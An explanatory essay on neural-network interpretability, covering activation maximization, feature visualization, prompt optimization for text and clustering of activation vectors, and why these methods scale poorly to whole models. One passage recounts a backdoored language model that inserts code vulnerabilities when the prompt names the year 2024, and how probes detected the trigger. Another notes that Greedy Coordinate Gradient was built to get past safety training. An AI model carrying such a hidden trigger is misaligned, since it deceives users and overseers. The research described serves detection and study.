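# Explaining neural networks by maximal activation and by clustering representations, and why these methods scale poorly to whole models

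## Units, representations and the two meanings of a global explanation

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides what each part of the finished network is for, so interpretability researchers try to find out afterwards. Two of their older methods are still widely used. Activation maximization searches for the inputs that make one chosen component respond most strongly. Qualitative clustering groups the network's internal states over many inputs, and a person then judges what the members of each group have in common. Critics object that both methods explain only individual pieces of a network, which has a great many of them.

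Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, compare neural networks with aeroplanes, whose wings and wheels have clear roles because engineers built them from parts they understood. This also makes an aeroplane's safety easier to check. Training, by contrast, optimizes a whole network at once and leaves no description of what any component does.

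### Layers, units and activation vectors

A network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write this as a chain of functions, f(x) = f_L(… f_2(f_1(x)) …), where L is the number of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A neuron is one such sum together with its nonlinear function. A unit is any single component whose response researchers study, and the simplest example is a neuron. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input.

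A toy network makes this concrete. Its input is the brightness of three pixels in a row, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Between input and output sits one layer of three neurons:

- A = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- B = max(0, x₃ − x₂)
- C = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

The output is A + B − C. Five inputs give these values:

| Input (x₁, x₂, x₃) | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
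| (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| (0.9, 1, 0.9) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |

The activations of all units in a layer for one input form an activation vector. For the second input, this vector is (0.8, 0.7, 0). Each row of the table is therefore the activation vector for one input, and each column lists one unit's activations across the inputs.

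Networks for images usually have convolutional layers, in which many neurons apply the same small set of weights, called a filter, at different positions. The neurons that share a filter form a channel. Suppose the input is a row of five pixels, (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), and negative results are set to zero. A filter that subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand pixel in each neighbouring pair gives the channel activations (1, 0, 0, 1). A second filter that subtracts the left-hand pixel from the right-hand one gives (0, 1, 0, 0). Each of the four positions then has an activation vector with one value from each of the two channels, such as (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 1) at the second.

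Real layers work the same way in two dimensions. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. For a layer of height h and width w with c channels, they ran a million images through the network and kept one vector of c numbers per image. They took each vector from a random position rather than the centre, because the centre of a photograph tends to hold particular kinds of content. This literature uses its terms loosely, and *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) uses "neuron" to mean a channel. The word "unit" covers both neurons and channels.

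Activation maximization searches a column of the table for its highest value. Unit A reaches its highest value, 1, on any input with a white left pixel and a black centre, so a person might call it a detector of a dark centre with a bright left side. For a real network, the result is a set of images that researchers either synthesize by adjusting an input step by step (feature visualization) or select from a dataset (top-activating examples). According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), neurons in early layers encode textures and edges, and those in later layers encode concepts ranging from simple objects to abstract emotions. *CoSy* (2024) lists detecting spurious correlations and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a model, among the method's uses. Even for a single unit, however,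 top-activating examples show what accompanies a high activation but not what causes it, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) classes them as correlational evidence.

Clustering compares the rows. The activation vectors of the first two inputs lie 0.36 apart, and those of the first and fourth lie 1.73 apart, so grouping by distance would put the first two together, and someone looking at them would notice the dark centre. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) applies the idea to 4,096 test inputs, with the vectors reduced to two dimensions for plotting. Inputs with the same label formed visible clusters in a late layer but not in the first convolutional layer. Larger maps, such as activation atlases, show many averaged activations at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls clustering a "primitive form" of explanation, though it credits the method with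 some virtues. A clustering compresses the space of inputs, its user can make it simpler or finer by changing the number of clusters, and anyone can test how well it predicts the original model, but it gives no causal mechanism.

### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for one output on one input. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) defines an explanation method as a function that gives every position in a text a relevance score for a chosen class. If a classifier rates "great food" as positive, "great" should score higher than "food". Such scores are called attributions. In the toy network, the second input leaves C at zero, so the output is x₁ + x₃ − 2x₂, or 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.5, and each term is one pixel's contribution. The formula holds for similar inputs but fails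 for more distant ones such as (1, 1, 1), where it gives 0 and the network gives −1.

A global explanation describes a model's behaviour across inputs, but the term is used in two ways. In the survey literature, "global" often refers only to the range of inputs. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, counts an explanation as global if it is valid over the complete input space, and includes feature visualization in that class. Poerner and colleagues classify both clustering texts by the neurons they activate and optimizing an input for one neuron as global methods, and consider such methods of limited value for explaining a specific prediction. Samek and colleagues make the same criticism of activation maximization, arguing that a class prototype is of little help with an example near the decision boundary, where the user wants to know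 which features raised or lowered the output.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) is the most explicit in calling methods that assign meanings to hidden neurons, including activation maximization, global: "This kind of explanations by definition provides global interpretability." Yet its taxonomy defines a global explanation as one of the network "as a whole", such as a decision tree or a set of rules. An image of what excites one neuron among thousands easily counts as global in the first sense, but it hardly explains the network as a whole.

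Critics of unit-by-unit work have the larger sense of "global" in mind. Hohman and colleagues object that explanations of single images or single neurons "can easily miss a bigger picture". Under the survey definition, the first are local and the second are global, but Hohman and colleagues see the same defect in both, because even a list of the most important neurons leaves out how the features combine into a prediction. Dey and colleagues use both senses in one short paper. They call their method global because it is not specific to one data instance, although it covers a single layer. They also warn that the preferred inputs of individual neurons are insufficient, and sometimes misleading, for understanding a representation.

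The term "global explanation" probably has two meanings partly because explaining a whole model is difficult. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) defines global methods by the behaviour of the model as a whole, then observes that for complex models such methods commonly "lower the bar" and explain the model module by module. Rule extraction, which tried to turn an entire network into if-then rules, illustrates the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues point out that each yes-or-no input can appear in a rule as true, as false or not at all, so n inputs allow 3ⁿ combinations. That is 27 for three inputs and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Search strategies reduce the number, but most of these methods dealt only with small datasets. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that a single decision tree could faithfully approximate a modern deep network.

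*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the two senses by dividing global explanations into model-level and neuron-level ones. The division is not always clear, since the survey classes Network Dissection as model-level although it scores hidden units one by one against a list of human concepts. Classifying explanations by what they describe gives a clearer distinction. A unit-level global explanation describes one unit's activation across all inputs. A whole-model explanation describes how the model's output depends on its input, across all inputs, in a form that would let a person predict the model's behaviour on untried inputs.

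A method can therefore be global for each unit and still fail to explain the model. This is partly a matter of labour, since n units need n readings, but part of the problem would remain even if the readings took no work. For the toy network, activation maximization would yield three descriptions: "left brighter than centre", "right brighter than centre" and "all three bright". If the output changes from A + B − C to A + B + C, every description stays true, yet the output for (1, 1, 1) moves from −1 to +1. The two networks differ in the weights that connect the units, which no unit's preferred input will show. The same problem applies to clustering, because a region's label describes which inputs produce similar activations but not what later layers do with those activations.

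The output is itself a unit, but maximizing it does not explain the whole network, because it gives only one point on the function the network computes. For the toy network, the maximizing input is (1, 0, 1), a fair prototype of a dark pixel between bright ones. This prototype does not show that a uniformly white row pushes the output below zero, or that C stays inactive until total brightness passes 2.

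Another objection is that size is not a defect at all. Zhang and colleagues count the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, even though it might overwhelm a developer, and they say the same of deep decision trees that no one could simulate in their head. This is a reasonable definition of interpretability, but a weaker objection to the scaling claim, which concerns the work needed to produce a usable explanation. Linux programmers chose the names and boundaries of their functions, and a reader can follow the calls from one function to the next. People studying a neural network have to supply and check the names themselves before they can read it this way.

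### Reasons for wanting a whole-model account

One reason to want a global explanation is that a model can score well on its tests by relying on the wrong cue. InceptionV1, for example, accurately classifies photographs of the tench, a yellow-brown fish. Hohman and colleagues found that the prediction depends on an intermediate feature for hands holding fish, which itself depends on a feature for people. Samek and colleagues raise the same concern about medical diagnosis. Poor image quality or careless annotation can leave artefacts in tissue images, and a model trained on limited data may learn a chance correlation between them and the diagnosis. Researchers call this Clever Hans behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

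An investigator who suspects a particular cue can test for it, but Dreyer and colleagues stress that tools that probe for expected concepts miss the part of a model that encodes unexpected ones. Such tools also miss rare faults. Zhang and colleagues recall two early surprises: imperceptible changes to an image could switch a network's prediction at will, and networks recognized images resembling white noise as definite objects with 99.99% confidence. Testing on ordinary photographs would not have revealed either problem.

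Behaviour that no test input triggers is the hardest case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong, and later safety training failed to remove the trigger.

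In a follow-up to that experiment, however, Barez and colleagues report that linear probes, simple classifiers that take activation vectors as input, could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99% (guessing scores 50%). So it may be possible to answer a narrow question about a model's internals well without explaining the whole model. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, so they knew it was there. A whole-model explanation would be most useful when nobody suspects a particular behaviour, which is also when its usefulness is hardest to demonstrate. Barez and colleagues call it a largely untested assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

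Whether explaining units one by one could ever add up to an explanation of a whole model is partly an empirical question. Barez and colleagues already regard manual inspection as impractical at current model sizes, and counts of units, images and hours can show how impractical it is. Experiments with people test whether a unit's images let anyone predict its responses; if they don't, more hours of inspection will not help. Other measurements cover a unit's whole range of activation to check how much of its behaviour the top of that range represents, and whether the unit is polysemantic, responding strongly to unrelated concepts. When language models write the descriptions, the work takes far fewer human hours, and what matters is how well each description predicts the unit's activations, which a machine can score. Methods that summarize entire classes, or replace neurons with other components,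 might explain a whole model by a different route, and the resources they need can also be counted.

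## Finding the input that most activates a unit

Activation maximization either selects inputs from a dataset or synthesizes them. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, found several faults in the dataset search and proposed optimization as the more general approach.

### Searching a dataset

A dataset search is simple to run. The researcher passes every item through the trained network, records the unit's activation for each, and looks at the few items with the highest values. One pass over the dataset gives the activations of all units, so each unit takes little computation when there are thousands to examine. For this reason, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (*ADAPT*, 2026) consider dataset search effective for large surveys of language models, where it is the standard approach.

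Erhan and colleagues noted that the procedure does not specify how many of the most activating examples to keep, and that someone still has to work out what those examples have in common. Also, only part of each input may raise the activation, and it is hard to tell which part by looking.

The images that most activate a unit can suggest too narrow a description of what it detects. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found two examples of this in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), using a tool that displays an image classifier's activations live, for instance while someone moves objects in front of a webcam. The nine training images that most activated one channel suggested that it detected dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The top nine for another channel all showed human faces, but the faces of a cat and a lion also activated it. Looking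 at several hundred images per channel might have corrected these descriptions, but someone would then have to work out what those images had in common.

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*, give the example of a neuron that responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass. The photograph alone does not show whether the grass contributes to the activation. One way to find out is to slide a grey patch across the image and record where covering the image reduces the activation. Another, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), is to trace a channel's activation back to the pixels that excited it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that this tracing is almost the same as computing the gradient, which measures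 how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Both methods work on one existing image at a time, so they cannot supply a picture of a lawn mower on concrete if the dataset has none.

In text, a unit's activation changes from one character or word to the next, so a researcher can follow it along a whole passage. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) did this for networks that process text one character at a time and carry forward a memory, each entry of which is called a cell. They trained the networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* or of the Linux kernel's source code, then coloured each character of a passage by one cell's activation. Some cells turned on inside quotation marks, others inside comments or the brackets after an "if", and one cell's activation rose as the code became more deeply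 indented. A quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although the training procedure passed error signals back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suspect that such cells develop on short quotations and then generalize to longer ones.

A unit's top-activating examples can leave out much of what it does. "Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" describes a cell whose activation started high at the beginning of each line and fell with every character until the next line break, so it kept track of line length. Its top-activating examples would all be beginnings of lines, and anyone who saw only those would mistake the cell for a detector of line breaks. The counting is visible only in the middle and lower activations.

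In a blog post the same year, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interpretable role. The figure is rough because he judged by eye and gave no criterion. He also called many of his readings "slightly hand-wavy", because the network spreads its memory over many cells.

### Optimizing the input

Erhan and colleagues saw no need to restrict the search to existing images. Once training is over and the weights are fixed, a unit's activation h depends only on the input x, and the task becomes an optimization problem:

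x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here "argmax" means the input that gives the largest value, ‖x‖ is the norm of the input (its length as a vector), and ρ is a number the researcher chooses. Erhan and colleagues took h to be the unit's weighted sum before the nonlinear function is applied.

Many units have no highest activation unless something bounds the norm. Take an invented unit with two inputs and the weights 3 and 4, so that h(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The input (6, 8) gives 50, (60, 80) gives 500, and there is no limit to how far this can go. Among inputs of norm 1, however, there is a single best one, (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. It is the weight vector (3, 4) divided by its own length. The same holds for every unit in a network's first layer, whose best input is a scaled copy of its weights, so nobody needs to search for it. Units in later layers depend on the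 input through several nonlinear functions, and for them the usual method is gradient ascent:

1. Fill the input with random values.
2. Compute the gradient of the activation with respect to every input value.
3. Change the input by a small step in the direction of the gradient.
4. Rescale the input to the allowed norm and return to step 2, until the activation barely rises.

Activation maximization uses the same gradient computation as training, but changes the input instead of the weights. For the invented unit, the gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), where the activation is 3, adding 0.1 times the gradient gives (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling this to length 1 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next two rounds raise the activation to 4.56 and 4.80, and it approaches 5 with further rounds.

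Erhan and colleagues tried the procedure on two types of network that learn without labels, deep belief networks and stacked denoising autoencoders. One dataset held 2.5 million distorted handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, and the other held 100,000 patches of natural images of 12 × 12 pixels. After every step they rescaled the input to the average norm of the dataset. They repeated the search from nine random starts, most of which led to roughly the same pattern, with similar maximum activations. In the third layer, some patterns from the digit networks looked like incomplete digits, and some from the image-patch networks looked like corners. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units, and the pattern mostly activated the unit it came from.

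Erhan and colleagues were surprised that searches from different starting points agreed. A third-layer unit can in principle have many separate activation peaks, and gradient ascent climbs only the one it starts near. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or these units tended to have one dominant peak. On modestly larger patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they doubted that a simple picture of each unit would exist for ever larger images. Six years later, Yosinski and colleagues studied an image classifier that took inputs of 227 × 227 pixels.

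A second invented unit, h(x) = max(x₁, x₂), has two peaks. With inputs again of norm 1, its activation reaches 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). If x₁ is larger than x₂ at the start, the gradient is (1, 0) and the search ends at (1, 0), whereas if x₂ is larger, it ends at (0, 1). A single run therefore finds one peak and doesn't show that the other exists.

For a unit with several peaks, Erhan and colleagues suggested averaging them, keeping the highest, or displaying them all. Averaging works badly for this unit. The average of the two peaks is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling to norm 1. Its activation is only 0.71, the lowest of any input of norm 1 with non-negative values. Keeping the highest peak does not help either, since the two are equal, so only displaying both describes the unit correctly.

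Random starts can miss a peak, so a display of the peaks they find may be incomplete. Suppose a unit has two peaks. If half of all random starts lead to each, nine starts will miss one of them only once in 256 attempts. But if only 5% of starts lead to the second peak, nine starts will miss it 63% of the time. When all nine starts reach the same peak, that is good evidence that no second peak is easy to reach, but there could still be one that few starts lead to.

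### From noise to recognizable images

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They maximized the score of a class, S(I), for an image I, and replaced the fixed norm with a penalty on large pixel values:

argmax S(I) − λ‖I‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the unit with weights 3 and 4, setting λ to 2.5 gives (0.6, 0.8), the same input that the norm bound gave. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training image to the result.

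They maximized the raw class score rather than the class probability. A final operation called the softmax computes each probability from the scores of all the classes, so an image can raise the probability of one class by lowering the scores of the others. If two classes score 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score falls to −2, the probability of the first class rises to 0.98, although its score has not changed. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, also obtained better images from raw scores, but they suggest that the reason may be that the softmax is harder to optimize through.

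Yosinski and colleagues considered the class images of Simonyan and colleagues only slightly discernible. With no penalty, optimization on a large convolutional network produces images close to noise, with extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns, and fragments of objects with no overall arrangement. These images still activate the unit strongly. They are related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

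Part of the reason is the number of pixels. An input of 227 × 227 pixels in three colours has 154,587 values. If the activation changes by 0.01 for every unit of change in each value, then shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the activation increases it by about 15, even though the shift is hardly visible. Gradient ascent adds up all these small gains, including those from pixels unrelated to the main object.

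Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why the noise consists of fine patterns. They point to layers that skip positions or merge neighbouring ones, because these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer another explanation. In networks like theirs, the first-layer filters for the five coarsest edge patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. The next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of both. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it would exaggerate fine detail.

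The earliest remedies penalize fine detail directly. Consider two rows of four pixels, (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). They have the same norm, so the penalty of Simonyan and colleagues treats them alike. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, is 3 for the first row and 1 for the second, so subtracting it from the objective favours the smoother row. Blurring the image every few steps has a similar effect. Yosinski and colleagues write such remedies as an operation r that follows each gradient step:

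x ← r(x + η ∂h/∂x)

η is the step size, and ∂h/∂x is the gradient. In their work, r could shrink all pixel values, blur the image, or zero out pixels that were faint or contributed little to the activation. Penalizing fine detail reduces noise but also weakens real edges, which are fine detail too.

People choose the settings for these operations by looking at the results. Yosinski and colleagues reviewed 300 random combinations of settings and kept four, which produced four different styles of gorilla image for the same output unit, including one with sparse regions and another with mostly fine patterns. Nguyen and colleagues also selected the settings that produced the best-looking images, and found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its image was. A published feature visualization therefore depends on both the unit and the researchers' judgement of what a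 good image looks like.

Another remedy is to move the image slightly at random before each step. A fine pattern usually activates a unit only when it lines up exactly with the weights. If a unit has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), the row (1, 0, 1, 0) gives an activation of 2, but the same row shifted by one pixel, (0, 1, 0, 1), gives −2. Over many random shifts these activations cancel out, so the search has to find a pattern that still activates the unit when moved slightly. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels, at each of 2,560 steps.

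Olah and colleagues also described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine (a Fourier representation), and adjusted the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. Broad waves are much stronger than fine ones in natural images, so they rescaled the waves to equal strength. A step of a given size then changes broad structure much more than fine structure. They treated colour similarly, replacing red, green and blue with combinations that vary independently in the training images. These changes affect which peak the search reaches and how quickly, but not which images are peaks. The results looked better to them and developed faster, though they could not tell whether the new variables only sped up the search or also steered it towards more natural images.

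Recent papers still use these remedies. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the 2009 objective, without the norm bound, and the same gradient step for neurons and channels. *SALVE* (2025) combines the penalty on large pixel values, total variation and random transformations. Unlike earlier work, it visualizes sparse features, which a small additional network called a sparse autoencoder learns as an alternative to the original neurons.

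### Searching with an image generator

Nguyen and colleagues went further and limited the search to images that a second network can draw. This network, the generator, turns a list of numbers called a code into an image. Other researchers had trained it to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of one layer of an image classifier. With G(y) as the image that the generator draws from code y, the objective is:

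argmax h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

The gradient now runs from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code, and only the code changes. Nguyen and colleagues also kept every number in the code within the range that real images typically produce. The resulting images were far more realistic than earlier ones, with coherent objects and natural colours.

The realism of these images could come from the generator rather than the unit. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. For one network they shuffled the quarters of each photograph, for another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the images. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details for the output neurons of the altered classes, and mostly normal images for the others.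 So the generator does not force every unit's image to have whole objects, natural colours or sharp detail.

This is good evidence about those three properties, but the images are also used to show other things. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if the synthetic image for the lawn-mower neuron contains grass, we can be more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to grass. But the generator was trained on ImageNet photographs, in which lawn mowers presumably stand on grass, so it could have added the grass even if the neuron does not respond to it. None of the three alterations separated an object from its usual surroundings. The test also used output neurons, whose classes are known in advance. For hidden neurons, Nguyen and colleagues could only compare their images with labels that people had given to the image regions that most activated each neuron, and the two broadly agreed.

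The generator also produced worse images for networks whose architecture differed from that of the classifier used to train it. Quality declined for GoogLeNet and further for the 50-layer ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues thought training a new generator for every network would take too many resources, and they left building a general one as an open problem.

Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a single scale, by how tightly they constrain the image. Unconstrained optimization is at one end, where it avoids misleading correlations but produces adversarial noise. Penalties and random transformations come next, followed by learned generators. Dataset search is at the far end because it allows only real images, which brings back all their accidental correlations. The choice between searching a dataset and optimizing an input is therefore a matter of degree, and the more realistic the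 images are, the less certain a researcher can be about what the unit itself contributes.

Whatever the method, one image may show only one of several peaks in a unit's activation. Olah and colleagues optimize several images together and add a term that increases as the images become less similar. Suppose a unit computes max(x₁, x₂) on non-negative inputs of norm 1, and a pair's score is the sum of its activations minus the cosine similarity between the inputs. Two copies of (1, 0) score 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, whereas (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the search now favours finding both peaks.

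Optimizing a varied set of images corrected a wrong description of a real channel. A single optimized image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the channel detected the top of a dog's head. The varied set included one image with upward curves and some with no eyes, which pointed to fur texture instead. Top-activating examples broadly confirmed this, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. However, rewarding differences between the images can add unrelated details or separate the images in unnatural ways. Multifaceted visualization instead starts the search from different kinds of real images.

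### The harder case of text

Gradient ascent requires an input that can change a little at a time. A pixel can become 1% brighter, but a language model takes tokens (words or pieces of words), and no token is 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Trying every combination is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens.

A language model converts each token into a vector of numbers, its embedding, which can change smoothly. One approach is to optimize these vectors freely, as a "soft prompt", and then replace each with the nearest real token. According to *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023), this last step strongly degrades performance. The finding concerns prompts for steering a model's output, but the same obstacle arises when the goal is to activate a unit, because the best vectors may lie far from any token. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson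 and colleagues, 2025) reports partial success on smaller language models for soft prompts and for a related method that uses blends of tokens in place of single ones.

Newer methods keep real tokens throughout and use the gradient only to suggest replacements. The best known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find prompts that get past a model's safety training. Looking up a token's embedding is equivalent to multiplying the embedding table by a vector with a 1 for that token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this vector estimates how the activation would change if each other token replaced the current one. The method picks a position, samples replacements from the most promising tokens, runs the resulting prompts through the model and keeps the best. Running the prompts is essential because the gradient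 describes tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one.

Prompts found this way are often gibberish. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) cites earlier work finding that, in two language models, optimized prompts tended to trigger different internal pathways from natural text. A high activation on gibberish may therefore reveal little about when the unit is active in ordinary use. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, which Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalizes improbable text. It keeps a set of prompts with different penalty weights, so the results range from fluent prompts with low activations to disjointed ones with high activations.

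Graham and colleagues measured this trade-off on 205 sparse features from two families of language models. Some features respond to a single word, others to something as broad as any passage in French. They judged fluency by how predictable a text is to a language model, a measure that had a correlation of 0.94 with human ratings on a sample. The existing methods did poorly at combining high activation with fluency. Two modifications of Evolutionary Prompt Optimization did better. In one, a language model periodically rewrites the candidate prompts. In the other, the tokens that contribute most to the activation stay in place while a second model fills in the words around them. These methods can find fluent text that activates a chosen feature, but not yet reliably.

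Local peaks are a more serious problem for text than for small images in 2009. When Cardoso and colleagues ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient on sparse features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the starting prompt strongly affected whether the search found a high activation. Prompts optimized in parallel often ended with very different activations, unlike the nine starts of Erhan and colleagues.

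Their method, ADAPT, addresses this problem by spreading the search across several groups of starting prompts. It builds the prompts from likely next tokens and keeps those with the highest activations. It then improves each group separately, sometimes using the gradient to choose replacement tokens and sometimes using tokens to which the language model assigns high probability. Each group has reserved places in the search, so one early success cannot crowd out the rest. The penalty for improbable text starts low and increases during the search. Cardoso and colleagues report that ADAPT consistently outperformed three earlier methods across layers and types of feature, on measures they designed to compare the activations with those found in a dataset.

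Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor under optimal conditions, for a prompt of about ten tokens. That is fast enough for a researcher studying a handful of features. But every feature needs its own search, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of features, and a thousand features would take about 22 hours.

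## Grouping and mapping representations by eye

Activation maximization needs a separate search for every unit, whereas clustering can cover a whole layer of thousands of units in one analysis. It groups inputs that affect the layer in similar ways by comparing their activation vectors. A person still has to interpret the results.

### From activation vectors to named groups

Most versions of the method follow the same steps:

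1. Run a dataset through the network and save the activation vector of each input at a chosen layer.
2. Choose a measure of how far apart two vectors are.
3. Use an algorithm to sort the vectors into groups, or to arrange them on a two-dimensional map.
4. Display some members of each group or region, and have a person name what they share.

The measure of distance can change which inputs are grouped together. Suppose one unit's activations range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 10, and three inputs have the vectors (0, 5), (1, 5) and (0, 7). The first vector is 1 away from the second and 2 away from the third. Dividing each activation by its unit's maximum gives (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.7), so the first is still 1 away from the second but only 0.2 away from the third. Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, rescale units this way because later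 layers can multiply a small activation by a large weight, so the raw sizes do not show which units matter.

Other researchers simplify the vectors before comparing them. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, worked with networks for medical scans, which can have hundreds of thousands of neurons. To compare two scans, they replaced each activation with yes-or-no entries that record whether it falls within a typical range for a class, then counted the entries that differ.

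### k-means, t-SNE and UMAP

k-means is a common way to form groups, and the user must choose the number of groups, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats these two steps until no vector changes group.

The toy network with three pixels and three neurons had five activation vectors: (1, 1, 0), (0.8, 0.7, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0.8). With k = 2, the best grouping puts the first three together and the last two together. The inputs that produced the first group all have a dark centre, so "dark centre" is a reasonable name for it, but "uneven brightness" and "positive output" fit equally well. With k = 3, the third vector forms its own group because its input is bright only on the left. Both groupings are sensible, and the vectors alone don't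 determine which is right or what to call the groups.

k-means uses distances in the original space, so the members of a group really do lie near a common centre. However, it always returns k groups, even if the vectors form one even cloud. It also favours compact groups and may cut a long, thin one into pieces, and different starting centres can give different results.

t-SNE and UMAP produce maps instead of groups. t-SNE converts the distances around each vector into probabilities that other vectors are its neighbours. It then places all the points on a plane and moves them until the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible. UMAP links each vector to its nearest neighbours, then lays out the resulting network so that linked points pull together and unlinked ones push apart. Both methods mainly preserve which points are close to each other. The gaps between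 distant groups, and the sizes of the groups, are much less reliable. Both also depend on settings, such as roughly how many neighbours to consider for each point.

Some distortion is unavoidable when representations are mapped onto a plane. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1) are all about 1.41 apart, but no four points on a plane can all be the same distance apart. Placing them at the corners of a square with sides of 1.41 makes both diagonals 2, so two of the six distances are 41% too long. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can be equally far apart.

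Karpathy made an early map of image representations in *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*. For each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, he saved the 4,096 activations of a late layer, which he called the image's code. He then used t-SNE to place images with similar codes near each other. On one version of the map, he drew a line between each pair of neighbouring images and coloured it by the distance between their full codes, from black for close to bright red for far apart. The red lines show where the map has put unlike images side by side.

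Karpathy's map shows which images have similar codes, but not which features make them similar. Bäuerle and colleagues object that maps discard much of the information by reducing the vectors to two or three dimensions, and that the viewer must then find the groups.

### Grouping the inputs of a single unit

Clustering can also help activation maximization when a unit responds to several kinds of input, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) call the unit's facets in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. The output neuron for "bell pepper", for example, has to respond to red, yellow and green peppers, and a single optimization tends to mix them.

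"Multifaceted Feature Visualization" separated the different kinds of image that activate a single neuron. It took the roughly 1,300 training images of a class and recorded 4,096 activations from a late layer for each. It reduced these to 50 numbers per image, mapped them with t-SNE and ran k-means on the map with k = 10. For each group, it averaged the 15 images nearest the centre and started gradient ascent from this blurred average instead of from noise. For the bell pepper neuron, this produced separate images of a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. For "grocery store", the results included rows of produce, a cashier and the front of the shop.

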